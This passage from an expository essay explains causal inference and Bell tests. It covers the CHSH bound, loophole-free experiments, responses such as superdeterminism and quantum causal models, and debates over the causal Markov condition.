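*Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) gives a harder example with two hidden causes. No experiment on the three visible variables reveals that x directly affects z, but an experiment that also set the hidden causes would. A simpler machine shows how experiments can miss an effect. Suppose turning on a switch raises the chance that a lamp is on from 20% to 80% when a hidden part is in one position, and lowers it from 80% to 20% when the part is in the other. If the part is in each position half the time, the lamp is on 50% of the time whether the switch is on or off.

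Eberhardt concludes that randomised trials cannot serve as a gold standard for discovering causes without further assumptions. That is right if the aim is to find every arrow in a graph. But someone who only wants to know how the switch affects the lamp on average can randomise the switch and correctly find no difference. They would be wrong to conclude that the switch does nothing. They would have to open the machine and find the hidden part to discover that it does something.

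## Bell tests: experiments that ordinary causal models cannot explain

When two sensor readings in the light tunnel are correlated, researchers assume that one affects the other or that something else affects both. Hans Reichenbach generalized this assumption in 1956 as the principle of the common cause, which *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018) divides into two parts. The qualitative part is that if two events are correlated, one affects the other or they share a cause. The quantitative part is that if a shared cause fully explains the correlation, the correlation disappears once we take that cause into account. For example, the wet path and the green grass are no longer correlated when we consider only the times when the sprinkler is off.

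Introductions to causal models often state as fact that all correlations come from causal influences. According to *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019), people outside philosophy rarely discuss this principle, although they need something like it to treat two experiments as independent just because no mechanism connects them. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test the principle.

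### A game that no shared plan can always win

In a Bell test, a source sends one photon, a particle of light, to Alice and another to Bob, in separate laboratories. Each has a polarising filter with two possible angles, chooses an angle at random at the last moment, and records whether the photon passes. They then compare their records.

We can score each trial as a game. If Alice used her second setting and Bob used his first, they win when their results differ. For the other three combinations of settings, they win when their results match.

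Suppose the photons leave the source with a shared plan that fixes how each would respond to either setting. Alice and Bob win with the three matching combinations only if Alice's first result equals both of Bob's results and her second equals Bob's second. All four results are then the same, so they lose with the fourth combination, which requires Alice's second result to differ from Bob's first. Every plan therefore loses for at least one combination, and if the settings are random, Alice and Bob win at most 75% of the time.

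Physicists usually express this limit with a quantity called CHSH, after the initials of the four people who proposed it in 1969. Let A₁ and A₂ be the results that a plan gives for Alice's two settings, and B₁ and B₂ the results for Bob's, with +1 for "passes" and −1 for "does not pass". The product of two results is then +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. For any plan,

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₂ − A₂B₁ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₂ − B₁).

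B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is 2 or −2 for every plan, so its average over many trials, S, is at most 2. Alice and Bob win a share of trials equal to 1/2 + S/8, which is at most 75%. Photons that respond partly at random do no better, since we can always describe them as a mixture of fixed plans, as *Bell's go theorem* (2026) explains.

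This argument has three premises:

- *A shared cause accounts for the correlation.* Once we know the plan and the settings, Alice's result gives no further information about Bob's.
- *Neither side influences the other.* Alice's setting and result do not affect Bob's result, and his do not affect hers.
- *The settings are independent of the plan.* Every combination of settings meets the same mixture of plans.

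The last premise resembles the one that shuffling the cups provided in Fisher's experiment. In *Challenging local realism with human choices*, Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) describe a Bell test as "a randomized trial".

### What quantum theory predicts and what experiments found

Quantum theory predicts that entangled photons, which are prepared together in a certain way, will beat the 75% limit. Two entangled photons give the same result with probability cos²(θ), where θ is the angle between the two filters. Malus's law has the same form, but it describes a single beam passing through both filters, whereas each photon in this experiment meets only one.

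| Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Angle between them | Chance of matching | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° (first) | 0° (first) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 22.5° (first) | 45° (second) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 67.5° (second) | 45° (second) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 67.5° (second) | 0° (first) | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

Winning 85.4% of the time corresponds to S = 2√2, or about 2.83. Each photon passes its filter half the time whatever the settings, so Alice cannot send Bob a message by changing her filter.

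Einstein and others had argued that such correlations need a common cause, which quantum theory leaves out. Bell thought their argument was reasonable, but *Taming Entanglement* (2025) quotes him as saying that the "reasonable thing just doesn't work".

For decades, experiments agreed with quantum theory but left loopholes. If the laboratories are too close together, a signal could carry Alice's choice of setting to Bob's photon. Undetected photons leave another loophole. Suppose half the pairs have a plan that loses only if Alice uses her second setting, and her photon goes undetected whenever she uses it. The other half have a plan that loses only if she uses her first setting, and her photon goes undetected then. Alice would miss half of her photons, but she and Bob would win every trial they recorded.

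*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in Delft that dealt with both problems at once. The team used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel that far, and the team chose each setting and read out each result within that time. A third station signalled when the electrons were entangled, and the team counted every trial that followed such a signal. In 245 trials, S was 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20.

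Even if the equipment could adapt to earlier trials, a shared plan would produce a violation this large with a probability of at most 3.9%. That is weak evidence by itself, but two groups using photons got similar results within three months. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) gives corresponding probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ for the American experiment, 10⁻³¹ for the Vienna one, and 10⁻⁹ for a further test in Munich, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

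### Which premise to give up

At least one premise must be false, but the experiments do not show which. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of the field, says that no explanation is universally accepted.

| Response | What it says | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light influence | One side affects the other | Neither side influences the other |
| Superdeterminism | The settings depend on the plan or on something connected with it | The settings are independent of the plan |
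| Backward causation | The settings affect the photons' earlier properties | The settings are independent of the plan |
| Quantum causal models | The photons share a cause, but it does not remove the correlation | A shared cause accounts for the correlation |

Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, raise the same objection to the first three responses, which is that an ordinary causal model can reproduce the results only if its probabilities are finely tuned to hide some of its arrows. The objection does not cover versions of backward causation that contain causal loops.

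A simple model of faster-than-light influence shows the problem. The source tosses a coin for each pair, and Alice's photon passes if the coin lands heads. Bob's photon does the same as Alice's, unless Alice used her second setting and Bob used his first, in which case it does the opposite. Alice and Bob then win every time. Quantum theory allows them to win at most 85.4% of the time, and mixing some random results into the model would lower its win rate to that level.

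If the coin is fair, Bob's photon passes half the time whatever Alice does. But if the coin lands heads 60% of the time and Bob keeps his first setting, his photons pass 60% of the time when Alice uses her first setting and 40% when she uses her second. Alice could then send him a message faster than light by keeping the same setting for many trials. Nobody has observed such messages, so the coin in this model must be exactly fair. Alice's setting then affects Bob's results without changing how often his photons pass, which violates faithfulness.

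The controller in the wind tunnel also hid an effect, but there the researchers could explain why the influences cancelled. Antony Valentini has proposed a comparable explanation for de Broglie–Bohm theory, which includes faster-than-light influences. He suggests that these became undetectable as the particles settled into a kind of equilibrium, much as hot and cold water mix to an even temperature, so his version depends less on coincidence. Experiments could also support it, because small departures from equilibrium would allow faster-than-light signals, and Valentini has suggested where to look.

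*Superdeterminism* (Hossenfelder, 2020) argues that many complaints about fine-tuning assume probabilities that nobody knows. A pen balanced on its tip is suspicious because we have seen how easily pens fall over, but we have no similar experience of how often the basic laws of nature take one form or another. This is a good objection to calling a finely tuned law improbable. But anyone who accepts a model with a perfectly hidden influence must still accept a causal arrow that they could never use to change anything.

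Many causal discovery algorithms would miss this problem. Wood and Spekkens point out that a Bell test shows the same independences whether S is above or below 2. An algorithm that uses only independences therefore finds a graph with a hidden common cause, the explanation that Bell's argument rules out. To detect the problem, it would also need to use the strength of the correlations.

### A common cause without a plan

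Quantum causal models keep the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle and revise the quantitative part. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) allows the common cause to be a quantum system. Such a system need not contain a result for every possible measurement, so taking it into account need not make Alice's and Bob's results independent. The ordinary principle is a special case and still applies to sprinklers and paths.

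Treating the entangled pair as a quantum common cause limits which correlations can occur. Four correlations could arithmetically give S = 4, but a quantum common cause can give at most 2.83, so a reliable result of 3.5 would refute this account. A critic could still say that "common cause" only relabels the mystery, and there is some truth in this, since the theory does not explain what makes Bob's photon agree with Alice's.

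*Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* (2026) considers four people in a network who all need to announce the same random result. It proves that, if quantum theory is correct, they can do this perfectly only if all four share a common cause. It also derives inequalities that experimenters could use to confirm such a cause with imperfect equipment.

Another proposal is that the correlation comes from selection. If someone tosses two coins together many times and keeps only the matching results, those results are perfectly correlated, although neither coin affects the other and nothing affects both. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) argues that Bell correlations arise in a similar way. However, nobody discards unwanted results at the end of a good Bell test. *Taming Entanglement* instead places the selection at the beginning of the experiment. That selection would explain the correlation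 only if it could favour certain combinations of later settings and results, which is almost as surprising as the correlation itself.

### Settings from quasars and from people

Superdeterminism rejects the independence of the settings. *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) describes it as a computer program in which the part that chooses the plan can read the settings, and everything else can work in an ordinary way.

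The plan needs to depend only slightly on the settings to match quantum theory. Suppose the source uses four plans equally often, and each loses for a different combination of settings. If the settings are independent of the plan, each combination is paired with its losing plan 25% of the time. To match the quantum prediction, that share has to fall to 14.6%. *Bounding Freedom of Choice via Causal Network Embeddings* (2026) notes that larger values of S require more dependence, but that data from a standard Bell test cannot show how much there is.

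Experimenters have tried to make such a dependence less plausible by taking the settings from remote sources. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, pointed two telescopes on La Palma at quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Whether each photon was red or blue determined the angle of a polarisation measurement. The light left one quasar 7.8 billion years ago and the other 12.2 billion years ago. S was 2.65, which is 9.3 standard deviations above the maximum a shared plan would allow.

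Anything that affected both the settings and the entangled photons must therefore have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago, unless something altered or measured the quasar light on its way. The test left the detection loophole open, because Rauch and colleagues had to assume that the photons they detected were representative.

Abellán and colleagues used human choices instead. On 30 November 2016, people around the world typed zeros and ones into an online game, and 12 laboratories used them as settings in 13 experiments. About 100,000 people contributed 97,347,490 choices over the whole project. The choices were not very random, since people typed zero 52% of the time and switched digits 64% of the time. These patterns do not matter as long as they are unrelated to the particles. The results again contradicted a shared plan, but the choices reached the laboratories too slowly to exclude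 a signal from a person's choice to the distant detector.

In *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019), the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer deny that either experiment counts against superdeterminism. The quasar test excludes a recent common cause, but a superdeterministic law might connect the settings with the particles no matter how the settings were chosen. They write of the human choices that "one cannot prove freedom of choice by assuming freedom of choice". Their logic is right, because no randomising device can exclude a law that applies to all such devices, but the experiments do make a hidden physical mechanism much less plausible.

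### Whether superdeterminism would undermine randomised trials

If a hidden connection can bias any method of choosing settings, it might also bias random assignment in medicine. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser warned in 1976 that this kind of scepticism would lead us to dismiss nearly all experimental results. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to a tobacco lobbyist who blames a common cause for both smoking and cancer. When shown an experiment in which coin tosses decided which mice breathed smoke, the lobbyist replies that the coins must have picked the mice that were going to get cancer anyway. This excuse could explain any result, including those of experiments like this one, which Fisher's gene could not explain.

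Hossenfelder answers that scientists assume independence in mouse experiments because the assumption works. Denying it there explains nothing, because the denial fits any data. But the assumption's success with mice does not show that it holds for quantum particles, and quantum effects are negligible in objects as large as mice. A superdeterministic theory would also have to make specific predictions, including those of quantum theory.

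This reply shows that someone can deny independence in one place without denying it everywhere. But it does not explain the exception, because the settings in a Bell test often come from large objects. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, imagine using the same coin tosses to assign patients in a drug trial and to choose the settings in a Bell test. A superdeterminist has to say that the tosses are unrelated to the patients' health but related to the photons' hidden properties. Waegell and McQueen accept that this is logically possible, but think superdeterminists should explain what connects the coins to the photons. They call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" because its models are still at an early stage.

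Existing evidence also favours independence. *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (2026) describes a good random sampling procedure as one that has often been applied to visible properties without revealing any unexpected correlation. Scientists then assume, by induction, that it works for hidden properties too. This reasoning supports independence for both patients' unknown genes and photons' hidden properties, so anyone who accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second needs a reason.

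Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort defend superdeterminism by arguing that its hidden variables belong to the ultimate theory of everything, so we can't judge them by everyday experience of coins and patients. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, object that this assumes the theory is fundamental in order to protect it from criticism, which makes it metaphysical rather than scientific. The objection seems right, especially since Andreoletti and Vervoort add that their argument would hold even if physicists could never construct the ultimate theory, which makes this form of superdeterminism close to an article of faith.

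Hossenfelder and Palmer's version is more testable. They suggest measuring very similar particles in quick succession with a small, cold detector. If hidden details of the detector determine the results, successive results should resemble each other more than quantum theory predicts. Waegell and McQueen do not find the tests proposed so far compelling, and a failure to see the effect might only mean the detector was not cold enough. But a clear positive result would be evidence against the independence Bell assumed.

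None of this depends on whether people have free will, although physicists often call the assumption "freedom of choice". A coin toss can determine the settings as well as a person can. *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?* (2020) argues that the strongest objections to superdeterminism do not involve free will.

Supporters of backward causation also say that their view leaves experimenters free. *Disentangling the Quantum World* (2015) proposes that Alice's choice of angle affects her photon's earlier properties. Her choice then explains why those properties correlate with the angle, so nothing in the past has to control what she chooses. This avoids the threat to randomised trials, but Wood and Spekkens's objection remains, because Alice's choice must have this effect without changing how often Bob's photons pass.

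### What justifies the causal Markov condition

The causal Markov condition extends the common-cause principle to whole graphs, so if the quantitative part of the principle fails, the condition fails too. *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026) says that quantum correlations violate the ordinary version of the condition unless the causal explanation is finely tuned. Philosophers were already arguing about whether the condition holds for larger things, such as factories.

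One defence, which *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) attributes to Pearl, assumes determinism. Suppose the sprinkler and some background causes, such as a leaking gutter, completely determine whether the path is wet, and the sprinkler and other background causes, such as the soil, determine the colour of the grass. If we know the sprinkler is off, only the background causes can make the path or the grass vary. If those causes are independent of each other, the path and the grass are too. The proof is sound, but the usual reason to think the gutter and the soil are independent is that nothing connects them causally, so the defence relies on the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle.

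Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, tried to derive the condition from the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. In a simple version of the argument, someone wets the path with a bucket. If the path does not affect the grass, the grass stays as it was. Now suppose the sprinkler is off and the path is still sometimes wet. Whatever wets it acts like the bucket, changing the path but not the grass, so the path and the grass should not correlate. This argument depends on modularity, because it assumes that something can change the path without disturbing the mechanism for the grass.

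In Cartwright's counterexample, a factory machine makes both a product and a waste gas 80% of the time, and otherwise neither. If the two were independent given that the machine is on, they would appear together only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The bucket argument fails because the chance event that yields the product also yields the gas. Yet a worker could take the product off the conveyor belt without changing the gas, so people can manipulate each part of a system separately even when the causal Markov condition fails.

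In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument for the causal Markov condition, and rebuilt it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) replied that the argument was still invalid and that its conclusion was weaker than that condition. Cartwright also rejects their starting point, arguing in *Modularity* that there can be causes without modularity, as in California, where reducing class sizes also changed who taught the classes.

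Defenders of the condition usually answer that the factory's graph leaves out a variable. If we add a node for whether the machine worked, the product and the gas no longer correlate once we know whether it did. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) replies that even a realistic and complete set of variables does not guarantee the condition. It recommends looking for criteria that show when the condition holds, instead of arguing about whether it always does. That seems the better approach, since engineers can open a real machine and look for the cause of its occasional failures, such as a sticking valve.

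Adding a further variable does not repair the causal model for entangled photons. If a variable made Alice's and Bob's results independent, it would act as their shared plan, and they would win at most 75% of the time unless one of the other premises failed. Researchers who find an unexplained correlation between two diseases still have good reason to look for an unmeasured common cause, because nobody has found entanglement producing correlations between patients.
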